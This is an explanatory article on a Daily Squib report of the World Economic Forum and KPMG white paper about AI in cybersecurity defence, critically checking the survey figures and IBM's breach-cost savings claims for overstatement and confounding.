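# The Daily Squib's report that AI is cybersecurity's biggest catalyst for change, and the World Economic Forum paper behind it

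## What the Daily Squib published, and the report it described

Cybersecurity means keeping computers, networks and data safe from people who have no right to use them. Defenders have used artificial intelligence (AI) for years, in spam filters for instance. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read, write and reason about language and code, have given both attackers and defenders more ways to use AI. On 4 May 2026 the World Economic Forum, best known for its annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, published a white paper in Geneva on how defenders use AI. It produced the paper, *Empowering Defenders* (2026), with the accounting and advisory firm KPMG.

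Six days later the Daily Squib, a British website known for satire, published *Artificial Intelligence Emerging as a Key Competitive Advantage in Cybersecurity* (2026), a straight account of a real document.

### The item and the press release behind it

The item opens with a Geneva dateline and the statement that people now regard AI as "the single biggest catalyst for change in the industry". Its headline figures are that 94% of cyber leaders call AI a defining factor, 77% of organisations use it in their cyber operations, and heavy users save up to $1.9 million and around 80 days on the average breach (an incident in which someone gains unauthorised access to data). It then gives examples from KPMG, Accenture and IBM, and remarks from one Forum executive and one KPMG partner. It contains no jokes and no outside comment.

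Although the Daily Squib publishes satire, this item is not a spoof. It names the Forum, the Forum did publish the document, and almost every sentence has a counterpart in the Forum's press release. The Squib filed the item under Sci/Tech rather than its separate Satire category, but this is weak evidence because jokes also appear outside Satire. The site's front page of 12 November 2026, *UK POLITICAL SATIRE NEWS*, lists "King Charles III Considering Bringing Back Beheading" under World. The dateline does not distinguish the item either, because the site's jokes use the same format. The Squib's mobile page lists the cybersecurity item beside a story from "SCUNTHORPE - England" in which "Comical Starmer" reassures the Labour Party.

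The financial-markets site Mondo Visione posted that release, the World Economic Forum's *New Report Shows How AI Gives Cybersecurity Competitive Advantage* (2026), on 4 May. The Squib's text paraphrases it in nearly the same order. Most of the changes are synonyms, such as "catalyst" for "driver", but a few make the claims stronger. The Forum wrote that AI in cybersecurity was moving "from pilots to real-world deployment", which the Squib changed to "widespread operational deployment". The Squib also changed "indicates" to "concludes" and "significant advantages" to "a substantial defensive advantage". The Squib did not invent these claims, but the Forum's release is the better source for quoting them.

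The phrase "competitive advantage" in the Squib's headline also appears in the headline of the press release, and in a remark there by Akshay Joshi, who heads the Forum's Centre for Cybersecurity. It appears once in the white paper, in a table that compares building AI tools with buying them, as a reason why a company might build its own. The publishers chose to present the paper in terms of a "key competitive advantage", but nobody tested that claim. The Forum did not compare the business results of companies that use AI in security with those of companies that do not.

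Many other outlets used the same release. Scoop (2026), a New Zealand news site, ran it in full, and BusinessGhana reprinted it under the Forum's own headline. In India, the Daily Excelsior published *AI Gives Cybersecurity Competitive Advantage* under Satyaki Chakraborty's name, and it follows the release nearly word for word. *Report Shows Competitive Advantages of AI*, on an American trade site, reuses the release's three bullet points. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Adoption Is Enhancing Cybersecurity Measures, Report Reveals* is probably the most similar to the Squib's item, since it also rewords the release. All of these articles derive from the Forum's press release, so finding the 94% figure on many sites in several countries is not independent confirmation of it.

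### The site, and the date of the item

The satire writer Aur Esenbel founded the Daily Squib in 2007 and owns it, and advertising funds the site. These details come from *The Daily Squib* (Van Zandt, 2016), a profile on the ratings site Media Bias/Fact Check that was updated in May 2024. Van Zandt classes the Squib as a "hybrid" satire site, on which some stories are true. The Squib says it publishes political satire, breaking news and investigative journalism. Its pitch to advertisers mentions an interview that its editor gave to the Big Issue magazine about satire and fake news.

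Readers who misjudge the Daily Squib usually take its satire for news. In 2023, for example, Reuters investigated a widely shared Henry Kissinger quotation about controlling people through food, and the earliest version it could find was in a satirical interview the Squib had run in 2011. With the cybersecurity item, readers may instead dismiss a real report because a satirical site covered it.

The Daily Squib ran another Forum announcement on 13 June 2026, *New Technology Pioneers Are Building the Infrastructure for the Next Era* (2026), about 100 young companies from 23 countries. The November front page also lists an item on gender parity with "WEF Report Finds" in its headline. The site may run these items only because press releases cost nothing to publish.

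Anyone who cites the item should date it 10 May 2026, the day in its publication metadata, which give the author only as "Daily Squib". The date at the top of the page is a trap. The site's header prints the current day, so a copy of the item from three days later has 13 May above the headline, and a copy from any later month would show a day in that month. (The header also puts London at 17.7 °C in both the May copy and the November one.)

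The title can also mislead anyone searching for the paper. The cover reads "Empowering Defenders: AI for Cybersecurity", but the press release, and the Squib after it, use the name of the Forum initiative behind the paper, "AI and Cyber: Empowering Defenders".

### What kind of document the white paper is

The white paper, a document in which an organisation explains a subject and usually makes recommendations, is 33 pages long. Four of its seven lead authors work in cybersecurity at KPMG, and the other three work for the Forum. Joshi, one of the seven, signed the foreword with Laurent Gobbi, who leads KPMG's cyber and technology risk practice worldwide. The Forum quotes only Joshi and Gobbi in its press release.

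The first and longest part of the paper describes present uses of AI in cybersecurity through 20 case studies. The second advises executives on how to adopt it. The third looks ahead to AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps using tools, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. The World Economic Forum's publication page fairly describes the paper as "practical guidance".

The paper is based on case studies submitted by companies and public bodies that are partners of the Forum. The Forum also held interviews and a series of workshops, which brought together 105 people from 84 organisations in 15 industries. These people shared their experience, and the paper includes no votes or tallies from the sessions, so 105 is not a sample size.

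The white paper contains no new survey and no experiment. The 94% and 77% figures come from a survey for the Forum's earlier *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, and the breach savings come from a 2025 IBM report. Neither the Squib nor the press release makes this clear. The Squib presents the figures as what "a new report has found" and later states that the findings rest on the case studies, interviews and workshops.

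Each case study describes a challenge, a solution and an impact, as reported by the organisation that did the work. In KPMG's case, which is typical, the threat intelligence team, which collects information about attackers and their methods, trained an AI model on its existing records and gave analysts a chatbot to query them. KPMG reports a 25% increase in "operational efficiency", but the paper does not define the term, state the period of measurement, or compare the team with one that had no chatbot. The gain may be real, but nobody outside KPMG could check it from the paper, which KPMG co-published.

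The other cases vary in how precisely they describe results. Four of them (AXIS Capital, Allianz, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and Cybervergent) give no figure for the effect, and Microsoft gives only "from hours to minutes". None of the 20 describes a project that failed, as one would expect when organisations choose which of their own projects to submit. Readers can therefore learn from the collection that a use of AI exists and that its owners are pleased with it, but very little about how often such projects succeed.

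Ten of the 20 submitting organisations have a commercial interest in the subject because they sell security products or advice: Rubrik, KPMG, Microsoft, Accenture, Check Point, Google, IBM, Cybervergent, Dream and Batuta. IBM submitted a case about its own investigation system and also published the breach-cost figures. The contributors listed at the back include people from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Darktrace, which all sell security tools, and from consultancies such as EY and Boston Consulting Group. They also include staff of government cybersecurity agencies in Germany and Singapore, and researchers at Berkeley and MIT, so it would be unfair to dismiss the paper as marketing. People who build security tools know things about them that outsiders don't, but they also have a reason to be optimistic in public, and the paper has no independent measurements to check that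 optimism against.

According to the paper's disclaimer, the findings come from a collaborative process that the Forum "facilitated and endorsed", but the results "do not necessarily represent the views of the World Economic Forum" or of its members and partners. Such disclaimers are routine, though writing "the World Economic Forum has found" would still overstate the Forum's commitment to the findings.

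### The six functions, and the words that go with them

The World Economic Forum grouped the cases under the six security functions in the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2024. The Forum uses the functions only for sorting, and notes that many cases belong under more than one.

| Function | The work it covers | Cases | Submitted by |
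|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Managing risk and keeping security in line with the law and the needs of the business | 1 | Rubrik |
| Identify | Listing the organisation's systems and assessing their risks | 5 | KPMG, Microsoft, Accenture, Repsol, Check Point |
| Protect | Putting up safeguards that prevent attacks or limit the damage | 3 | Google, AXIS Capital, Dubai Electronic Security Center |
| Detect | Watching for suspicious activity and recognising breaches | 7 | Allianz, Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, Santander, IBM, Cybervergent, Aramco, ING |
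| Respond | Containing an attack and telling the people who need to know | 4 | PETRONAS, Standard Chartered, Dream, Batuta |
| Recover | Restoring normal operations and strengthening systems afterwards | 0 | None |

A hypothetical online shop that runs its own web server can illustrate how the functions differ. Its chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for the shop's security, governs by deciding which risks are acceptable and who answers for them. While identifying what they have to defend, the staff discover that the server has a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its settings that an attacker can use. To protect the server, they need to install a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. They install it a week late, when an attacker is already inside the server.

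The security operations centre (SOC) now handles detection. This team watches the shop's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Its tools raise far more alerts than anyone can study closely, so the analysts begin with triage, sorting the alerts by urgency and discarding those that need no action. Many alerts will be false alarms set off by harmless activity. How many depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all events that are malicious. If real attacks are very rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms.

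If the intruder has reached the customer records, the shop has had a breach. The SOC responds by cutting the server off from the network and cancelling the stolen passwords. The figure of 80 days concerns the breach lifecycle, which is the time from the start of the breach until the shop has found and contained it. Recovery comes next, when the staff restore the server from a backup and fix whatever let the intruder in.

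AI can be used at any of these points. An LLM might only summarise an alert for an analyst. Rubrik's case, the only one under "govern", is more elaborate. Rubrik uses three AI agents in sequence to review the security of its own products. The first reads the design documents and lists the risks, the second checks the code to see whether developers have dealt with them, and the third compiles the evidence Rubrik uses to decide whether to release the product.

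The table counts twenty volunteered cases, which cannot establish where adoption is furthest along. The Forum's conclusion nevertheless states that they illustrate where adoption is "most advanced", naming threat intelligence and incident response among other areas. The Forum does note that the cluster of cases under identify and detect fits its earlier survey. The sorting is also imprecise in places. Repsol's case, for example, is largely about its SOC but is listed under identify.

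The empty row, for recovery, is more informative because the Forum admits there, against the general argument of its paper, that the use of AI is "relatively limited in practice" and that most applications are conceptual or at an early stage of exploration. It suggests that AI could help to write recovery plans and test them against simulated failures, but the paper has no worked example for a company whose main worry is how to get running again after an attack.

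## How to check the claim that AI is the biggest driver of change

The claim that AI is the biggest driver of change in cybersecurity comes from one survey question in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), an annual report on cyber risk that the Forum writes with the consultancy Accenture.

### From the headline back to the survey

The Daily Squib calls AI the "single biggest catalyst", while the Forum's press release, as Scoop ran it, calls AI "the biggest driver of change in the field". The release's first bullet point says 94% of cyber leaders identify AI as "the defining force", but the text underneath says only "a defining force". The white paper cites the Forum's Outlook as having identified AI as "the most significant driver of change in cybersecurity". The Outlook has nearly the same sentence, but it says AI is "anticipated to be" the most significant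 driver in "the year ahead".

The Forum itself turned a forecast into a finding. In its January press release, preserved in Scoop's *New Report* (2026), it wrote that 94% of leaders "expect AI to be the biggest force shaping cybersecurity in 2026". In the white paper four months later, it restated their answer in the present tense, and the Squib had no reason to change it back. Respondents had been asked about a 12-month period ending around September 2026, so at least three of those months were still to come when the white paper appeared in May.

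Other outlets also added the word "single". ITEdgeNews' *AI is giving cybersecurity a competitive edge* uses the phrase "the single most powerful catalyst for change", which is very close to the Squib's wording. Computing's *Cyber fraud and geopolitics reshaping global threat landscape, warns WEF*, a trade-press article about the Outlook itself, reports that 94% of respondents identified AI as "the single biggest driver of change". This is wrong because the question let respondents choose more than one answer.

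### What the Forum asked

The World Economic Forum asked respondents which technologies on a list "will most significantly affect cybersecurity in the next 12 months" and let them select up to three. It had asked almost the same question a year earlier for its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), but those answers add up to about 100%, which implies that each person selected only one.

| Technology | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
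|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | 66% | 94% |
| Cloud technologies | 11% | 61% |
| Quantum technologies | 4% | 37% |
| Autonomous systems and robotics | Not listed | 26% |
| Convergence of office IT with the systems that run machinery | 13% | Not listed |
| Decentralised technologies, such as blockchain | 3% | 20% |
| Satellite and space technologies | 2% | 9% |
| Other | 2% | 3% |
| Total | 101% | 250% |

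The 2026 edition's total of 250% means that respondents ticked an average of 2.5 technologies each. If a quarter of them had ticked one technology and the rest had ticked three, the average would be exactly 2.5 (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3), and any larger share of single answers would lower it. At most about a quarter of respondents can therefore have chosen only AI. The others ticked two or three technologies, and the Forum did not ask them which came first.

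The headline figure means that 94% of respondents put AI among the three technologies they expected to affect cybersecurity most over the following year. The older figure of 66% is better evidence for the stronger claim that AI is the single biggest driver, because those respondents had to choose one. Axios' *AI seen as biggest cyber disruptor of 2025* (2025) reported that two-thirds expected AI to have "the biggest impact", which is a fair reading of that question.

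The figure for AI rose from 66% to 94% in the year between the two editions, but this doesn't show how much opinion about AI changed, if at all. Cloud computing also went from 11% to 61% and quantum technologies from 4% to 37%, and it is hard to believe that opinion about both changed so much in 12 months. The simplest explanation is that respondents could choose more answers in the later edition.

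The AI option was also broad. Its description included both "malicious use of AI" and "AI-driven detection and response", so a security chief who feared AI-written scam emails and one who had just bought an AI detection tool would have ticked the same box. In 2025 the Forum treated the answer mainly as a worry, titling the chart "Cybersecurity vulnerabilities anticipated in 2025" and writing of "the recognition of AI-driven cybersecurity risks". In the white paper, which urges defenders to adopt AI, the World Economic Forum uses the 94% to show AI's "strategic importance". The survey doesn't separate respondents who were worried about AI from those who were enthusiastic, so the 94% doesn't measure confidence in AI for defence.

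### Who answered

The Outlook survey ran from 25 August to 1 October 2025. The World Economic Forum received 873 responses from 99 countries, used eight demographic questions to decide who was qualified, and kept 804 people from 92 countries. They included 316 CISOs, 105 chief executives and 123 other top executives, such as chief risk officers. The remaining 260, nearly a third, held other positions, and the Forum mentions academics, members of civil society and public-sector cybersecurity leaders. "Cyber leaders" is a loose description of this group, and "global business leaders", the January press release's term for all 804, is even less precise.

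If the 804 were a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error on the 94% would be

1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 804) ≈ 0.016,

or about 1.6 percentage points either way. This is a small margin. The same formula gives about 5 points for the 66% in the 2025 edition, for which the World Economic Forum received 409 responses and kept 321.

But the formula only covers the chance that a random selection happens to include too many people of one opinion. It assumes that everyone in the population was equally likely to end up in the sample, and here nobody drew a random sample. The Forum doesn't report how many people were invited or what share responded. It thanks 14 organisations for contributing to the survey, including the professional association ISC2 and Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority, but doesn't explain what they did. They may well have passed it on to their members. For the next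 edition, IAPH, an association of the world's ports, published a notice titled *WEF launches 2027 cybersecurity outlook survey*, with a link to the anonymous questionnaire. If the Forum recruited for the 2026 edition in the same way, the respondents were people who saw an invitation and chose to answer it.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 80% of all security leaders would put AI in their top three, and that these leaders are four times as likely as the others to fill in a questionnaire about the future of cybersecurity. They would then supply 16 of every 17 responses, and the survey would report 94%. The margin of error would still be 1.6 points. With a hundred times as many respondents, it would shrink to 0.16 points, but the result would still be about 14 points too high.

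The same arithmetic can also support the survey. If the true figure for AI were 61%, the same as cloud's score, people who favoured AI would have to be about ten times as likely to respond as people who didn't for the survey to show 94%. That large a difference seems unlikely. AI probably does belong at the top of the list of technologies, particularly as it also came first by 53 points when respondents had one choice each. The exact figure of 94% is much less reliable than its prominence in the headlines suggests.

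### AI beside geopolitics, fraud and ransomware

The list contained only technologies, but other things can also drive change. A respondent who expected wars, new laws or a shortage of trained staff to matter more than AI had no way to say so.

In the same report, the World Economic Forum writes that geopolitics "remains the top factor influencing overall cyber risk mitigation strategies", which are organisations' plans for making attacks rarer or less harmful. The claims about AI and geopolitics come from different lists, so they don't contradict each other. Asked what they take into account in those plans, 64% of respondents ticked geopolitically motivated attacks, 49% disinformation and 41% natural disasters, among other things. They could tick as many as they liked, and AI was not an option. The Forum never asked anyone to choose between AI and geopolitics, so people writing about either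 can quote the Outlook to claim that their subject comes first.

The survey question closest to a direct comparison between AI and other factors was about which cyber risks concerned people most. The options included "AI vulnerabilities" and familiar threats such as ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays) and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). Chief executives ranked fraud and phishing first and AI vulnerabilities second. AI was not in the top three for chief information security officers (CISOs), who ranked ransomware first, supply chain disruption second and the exploitation of software vulnerabilities third. In organisations that considered themselves highly resilient, AI came fifth.

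The headline could still be true despite these rankings. Weaknesses in AI systems are only one part of AI's effect on security, and criminals can also use AI to carry out fraud and ransomware attacks. Still, the people who run security day to day ranked three other threats above AI, which a reader who knew only the 94% figure would not expect.

### What the 77% counts

The other headline figure comes from a question about the present, which respondents were in a better position to answer. The World Economic Forum asked whether their organisation had "implemented any AI-enabled tools to fulfil its cybersecurity objectives", and 77% said yes.

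The 77% figure counts organisations that use "any" AI for cybersecurity, so it includes both a company whose email filter uses machine learning and a bank that lets AI agents investigate attacks. As the Forum points out, suppliers also add AI features to products through routine updates, so some organisations will have become adopters without deciding to. The figure doesn't measure how much work the tools do or whether they do it well. The press release says 77% of organisations use AI "in their cyber operations", which is technically correct but suggests something more substantial than an email filter.

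The most common use was detecting phishing and other email threats, at 52%. The next most common were detecting and responding to intrusions or unusual activity (46%), automating security operations (43%), analysing user behaviour to spot an insider or a stolen account (40%) and threat intelligence (39%). The Forum's text lists the uses at 52%, 46% and 40% as the main ones but leaves out automation, although its chart includes it at 43%.

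Respondents could select only three uses of AI, which probably made the figures for individual uses too low. If the percentages are shares of all respondents, as the white paper treats them, the average adopter selected 2.96 uses. That would mean almost every adopter reached the limit, and many may have had other uses they could not report. The overall figure of 77% could still be too high if enthusiasts were more likely to respond.

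Adoption also varies by type of organisation. The World Economic Forum reports that 93% of large companies, 83% of medium-sized ones and 78% of small ones have adopted AI tools, compared with 70% of public-sector bodies and 45% of non-governmental organisations. The 15-point gap between large and small companies is smaller than one might expect from the Forum's warnings about small organisations falling behind. But the Forum counts companies with annual revenue below $250 million as small. That includes companies with hundreds of employees and a security team, so the 78% figure is a poor guide to adoption at a dental practice or a shop with ten staff.

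Among respondents, 54% named a lack of knowledge or skills as an obstacle to using AI for security, 41% named the need for a human to check AI-generated responses before anyone acts on them, and 39% were unsure about the risks. Roughly a third cited a lack of money, and a similar share cited an unclear business case, which fits poorly with the press release's claim that adoption brings "clear gains". The Forum counts human checking as an obstacle in this chart, yet elsewhere in the Outlook it recommends keeping human judgement at the centre. For some respondents, human checking may have been what made their AI tools safe to use.

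### The "unprecedented pace"

The Squib says AI is transforming cybersecurity "at an unprecedented pace". The press release has only "rapidly reshaping", so the Squib may again have chosen a stronger synonym. The World Economic Forum does use the phrase in the Outlook, but about something narrower: "AI vulnerabilities are accelerating at an unprecedented pace". The Forum's evidence is that 87% of respondents identified these vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025.

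The World Economic Forum asked respondents whether each of seven risks had increased, decreased or stayed the same, and 87% said AI vulnerabilities had increased, compared with 77% for fraud and phishing. The share of people who notice an increase does not measure how fast the risk grew. A risk that grew by 1% would score 100% if everyone noticed, and would rank above a risk that had doubled if a few people missed the change.

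To show that a pace is unprecedented, someone would have to measure the same thing over several years and compare it with an earlier upheaval, such as the move to cloud computing. The Forum doesn't do this in any of its documents. The closest measure in the Outlook is the share of organisations that check the security of AI tools before deploying them, which rose from 37% to 64% in a year. That is a big increase, even if some of it comes from the change in who responded. But it measures how careful organisations are with AI, and there is no matching figure for any earlier technology. In the white paper, the World Economic Forum cautions that the "pace and depth of adoption vary considerably".

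### What executives' opinions are good evidence for

Executives are the best source on what worries them and what they intend to do about it. The Outlook survey is decent evidence that AI had the attention of the people in charge of security in the autumn of 2025. Axios concluded from the previous edition that companies' IT budgets would follow their concerns. That may be all a supplier, a job-seeker or a CISO preparing a request to the board needs to know. Executives' reports about their own organisations, such as whether they have bought AI tools or lack the staff to run them, are also better evidence than their forecasts for the whole field.

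The respondents' opinions are much weaker evidence about causes. A CISO sees the incidents at one organisation, and often can't tell whether the author of a phishing message had help from AI. Much of what CISOs believe about the wider world comes from the news, conferences and the companies that sell them software. Because they share these sources, agreement among 804 people is much weaker evidence than 804 independent observations would be.

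Opinions about a threat can also change when the threat has not. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the share of respondents whose main concern about generative AI was its use by attackers fell from 47% to 29%, while concern about data leaks rose from 22% to 34%. The World Economic Forum sensibly wrote that attention was moving elsewhere while the arms race between attackers and defenders "continues to intensify", rather than concluding that attackers had become less dangerous. A rise in concern should be read with the same caution, since it may not mean the threat has grown.

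The 12 months that respondents were asked to predict are now over, but nobody can check their answers, because "most significantly affect" does not refer to any quantity. If the Forum had asked them to estimate the share of serious breaches in which attackers would use AI, or how much faster defenders would contain them, it could now compare the forecasts with what happened. AI may well have been the biggest driver of change in that period, but evidence for that would have to come from records of attacks, losses and response times.

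## How to check the claim that AI lowers the cost of a breach

The headlines' claim of a "competitive advantage" rests mainly on savings of $1.9 million and about 80 days per breach. The World Economic Forum took both figures from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. The Ponemon Institute, which studies privacy and information security, did the research, and IBM sponsored, analysed and published it.

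### From an average to "up to $1.9 million"

IBM compared organisations that had suffered a breach. Those that used "AI and automation" extensively in their security work paid an average of $3.62 million, $1.9 million less than the $5.52 million average for those that used none. The breach lifecycle averaged 204 days for extensive users and 284 days for non-users.

The white paper reports these differences accurately, but the Forum's press release, as Scoop ran it, uses the phrase "up to $1.9 million", and the Squib kept those words. "Up to" normally introduces a maximum, but IBM's figure is the difference between two averages, and individual organisations in either group could have paid far more or far less. IBM (2025) wrote "an average $1.9 million" in its own press release. Smart Cities World's *How AI can give defenders a competitive advantage* repeats "up to" from the Forum's release,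 but at least credits the figures to IBM's report.

The Forum also dropped the words "and automation". Automation can be very simple, such as a script that locks an account after ten wrong passwords, and it needs no AI. IBM put AI and automation in one category, so nobody can work out from the published figures how much of the difference belongs to AI. (IBM drops automation too, in the heading above its own finding.)

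### How IBM and Ponemon build the figure

For the 2025 edition, Ponemon recruited 600 organisations in 16 countries and regions that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. It held 3,470 interviews, nearly six per organisation, with people who knew about the breach and its costs, such as chief executives, CISOs, finance heads and IT staff. Security Management's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* (2025) mistakenly gives the number of interviewees as 34,652, which is the total since the series began in 2005.

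IBM counts four kinds of cost, which add up to the 2025 average of $4.44 million:

| Cost | What it includes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | Investigators, audits, crisis management, briefing the board | $1.47 million |
| Lost business | Downtime, customers who leave, damage to reputation | $1.38 million |
| Response after the breach | Help desks, credit monitoring for victims, lawyers, fines | $1.20 million |
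| Notification | Letters and calls to victims, dealing with regulators | $0.39 million |

These amounts are the interviewees' estimates, not figures from company accounts. For each type of cost, the interviewee marked a position on a number line instead of giving an exact sum. IBM says this protected confidentiality and persuaded more organisations to take part, which is plausible, but it makes the answers less precise. Lost business is probably the least reliable category, because someone has to guess how many customers left or never came, and Ponemon then extrapolates their value.

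Ponemon also leaves out very small and very large breaches. The breaches it studied for the 2025 edition exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records each, and IBM warns against using the report's averages to estimate the cost of a breach of millions of records. The report is therefore little help to a bank worried about losing all its customers' details.

The weakest term in the comparison is "extensive use". Organisations described their own use as extensive, limited or none, and IBM doesn't define these levels in the report. Two firms with identical tools could have ended up in different groups.

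The headline comparison also leaves out the largest group. In 2025, 32% of organisations reported extensive use, 40% limited use and 28% none. IBM gives no average cost for the limited users, but anyone can estimate it, because the three groups together must produce the overall average. With L as the missing figure, in millions of dollars:

0.32 × 3.62 + 0.40 × L + 0.28 × 5.52 = 4.44, so L ≈ 4.34

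Applying the same weighting to the three groups' breach times gives 242 days, close to the 241 IBM published, so the method seems to work. By this method, breaches cost limited users about $1.2 million less than non-users, and extensive users only about $0.7 million less than limited users. Even if AI caused the whole difference, an organisation that already uses some AI should not expect to save $1.9 million by using more.

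### The 2026 edition

The Forum used the newest figures available in May, but IBM replaced them on 29 July 2026 with its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026). The new report covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM's page for the report gives a cost difference of $1.93 million between extensive users of AI and non-users. *Policy without control* (2026), an article on the legal technology and security site ComplexDiscovery, gives the averages used to calculate that difference.

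| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, all organisations | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Extensive use of AI and automation | $3.62 million | $4.00 million |
| No use | $5.52 million | $5.93 million |
| Difference in cost | $1.90 million | $1.93 million |
| Average lifecycle, all organisations | 241 days | 247 days |
| Extensive use | 204 days | 215 days |
| No use | 284 days | 280 days |
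| Difference in lifecycle | 80 days | 65 days |

The current figures for the claim are $1.93 million and 65 days. The average breach overall costs $4.99 million, a record for the series. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) wrongly gives that average as $6 million, which is IBM's (2026) average for breaches in which the attackers used AI.

IBM's new press release also applies the savings figure too broadly. It attributes savings of "almost $2 million" to companies that "reported using AI and automation", leaving out the word "extensively". According to the release, one in four organisations used none. Combined with the overall average, this implies that users at all levels paid about $4.7 million on average, only about $1.25 million less than non-users. Limited users paid roughly $5.3 million on average, so most of the gap in 2026 lay between limited and extensive use,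 whereas in 2025 most of it lay between limited use and none. Ponemon recruits different organisations each year, so the shift may only reflect a change of sample. Still, a buyer who wanted to know how much AI is enough would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two editions.

In 2025 the average cost of a breach fell by 9%, which IBM attributed to faster containment "driven by AI-powered defenses". In 2026 the average rose by 12%, even though the share of extensive users had risen from 32% to 36% and the share of non-users had fallen. This casts doubt on IBM's explanation. AI defences may have helped in both years while something else, such as more capable attackers, pushed costs up in 2026, but something else could equally have pushed costs down in 2025. In the 2026 edition, costs were up by about 10% among extensive users and 7% among non-users, and the gap in breach times narrowed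 mostly because extensive users took 11 days longer than the year before.

### Why the gap need not be an effect of AI

An invented example shows how such a gap can arise when AI does nothing at all. Suppose that a breach costs a well-run firm $4 million and a badly run firm $6 million, whatever tools they use. Suppose also that well-run firms are keener to buy AI, so that 80% of AI users are well run, compared with 20% of non-users. The averages are then:

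- AI users: 0.8 × $4 million + 0.2 × $6 million = $4.4 million
- Non-users: 0.2 × $4 million + 0.8 × $6 million = $5.6 million

In this example, AI users pay $1.2 million less per breach, but AI doesn't cause the difference, so a press release announcing that AI saves $1.2 million would be wrong. If a badly run firm bought the same AI tools, its next breach would still cost $6 million. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a third factor, in this case good management, affects both who uses AI and what a breach costs. Comparing well-run users only with well-run non-users would show no difference.

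IBM's figures give some reason to suspect that staffing confounds the comparison. In the 2025 edition, organisations with a serious shortage of security staff paid an average of $5.22 million per breach, and those with little or no shortage paid $3.65 million. That $1.57 million gap is nearly as large as the one for AI, and firms with enough skilled staff are probably also the ones able to run AI tools extensively. If 80% of extensive users and 20% of non-users had enough staff, as in the invented example, staffing alone would produce a gap of about $0.94 million (0.6 × $1.57 million), half the gap IBM reports for AI.

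The same edition shows similar gaps for other practices. Organisations that build security checks into software development from the start (DevSecOps) paid $1.13 million less than those that did little or none of it. Heavy users of software that collects and analyses security logs paid $0.92 million less than light users and non-users. These two gaps and those for staffing and AI add up to $5.52 million, exactly the average cost of a breach at an organisation without AI. If each gap were a separate saving, a firm with all four would pay nothing for its breaches. The gaps must therefore overlap a great deal, presumably because the same well-funded organisations tend to do all of these things.

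IBM also estimated the cost difference associated with each of 30 factors "in isolation", relative to the overall average. Breaches cost about $224,000 less than average with AI-driven insights, $227,000 less with DevSecOps and $192,000 less with employee training. These amounts are not directly comparable with the $1.9 million, because they measure the difference from the average, not from organisations that lack the factor. They do suggest that AI is one of many useful practices, with no special lead over the others.

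Differences between countries are another possible confounder, since the average breach in 2025 cost $10.22 million in the United States and $1.22 million in Brazil. If non-users were concentrated in countries where breaches cost more, AI would look more effective than it is. IBM's *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026) reports that breaches in India cost extensive users of AI 213 million rupees and non-users 316 million, a difference of 33%. The worldwide difference that year was also 33%, so the mix of countries probably doesn't explain it, though India is only one case. Differences in how well firms are run could still explain the gap, both in India and worldwide.

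The time savings are less consistent within individual countries. In India, extensive users identified breaches 61 days sooner than non-users but took six days longer to contain them (81 days against 75). IBM's *2025 cost of data breach UK* (2025) gives a difference in total time of 42 days for Britain, about half the worldwide figure. National results come from small groups. British organisations made up 8% of the 2025 sample, or about 48, which leaves around 16 for each level of AI use if the levels were equally common. IBM (2026) reports a sample of 34 for the Benelux countries.

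### What IBM concedes, and what its critics add

IBM calls the link between AI and lower costs a "correlation" in the body of its report, right after saying that AI and automation "continue to drive down breach costs". Near the end, it lists serious limitations of the study. Ponemon did not choose the sample scientifically, so margins of error don't apply. Nobody tested whether the organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did. IBM believes the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes. It also says it left variables out of its analysis and cannot determine how far they might explain the results.

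IBM's advice to executives includes little of this caution. Its *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes AI and automation as "delivering an average savings of USD 1.93 million per breach" and AI as "a core control mechanism". IBM sells security tools of this kind.

ComplexDiscovery's central objection to the 2026 figures is that the study doesn't control for the maturity of security programmes, and mature programmes "may both adopt these tools and contain breaches faster" for reasons Ponemon didn't measure. The objection seems logically sound to me, though ComplexDiscovery doesn't estimate how much of the gap would disappear with that control. In May, the same outlet had opened its article on the white paper by saying that AI was moving "from promise to proof", citing the $1.9 million as evidence, and did not mention the problem.

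YouTube Library's *Methodology Behind Annual Data Breach Cost Report* summarises a video in which IBM defends the method. IBM says that Ponemon has used the approach for many years, interviews thousands of people with experience of breaches, and excludes extreme cases to get realistic averages. These are fair answers to doubts that a mid-sized breach costs several million dollars, but they don't address whether AI is the reason some organisations pay less.

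Other records of losses could help check the costs. Insurers' claims files show what they paid out, but not uninsured losses such as customers who leave. Cyentia, a security research firm, analyses data on past cyber losses. Neither kind of data would show an effect of AI unless it also included which tools each victim had used and how well it ran the rest of its security.

### Does speed explain the savings?

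IBM has a plausible account of how AI could reduce costs. Vishal Kamat, an IBM vice president, told Security Management that AI tools automate steps that people used to do by hand and summarise the data from an organisation's systems, so that staff can tell sooner whether an incident is happening. Investigators then bill for fewer days, and the intruder has less time to steal data.

Shorter breaches did cost less, averaging $3.87 million in the 2025 edition for a lifecycle under 200 days and $5.01 million for longer ones. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives $4.32 million and $5.65 million for the following year. But the direction of cause is uncertain here too, because a complicated breach takes longer to resolve and costs more whatever tools the defenders have. Speed also probably accounts for only part of the $1.9 million gap between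 AI users and non-users, since the 2025 difference between quick and slow breaches was $1.14 million.

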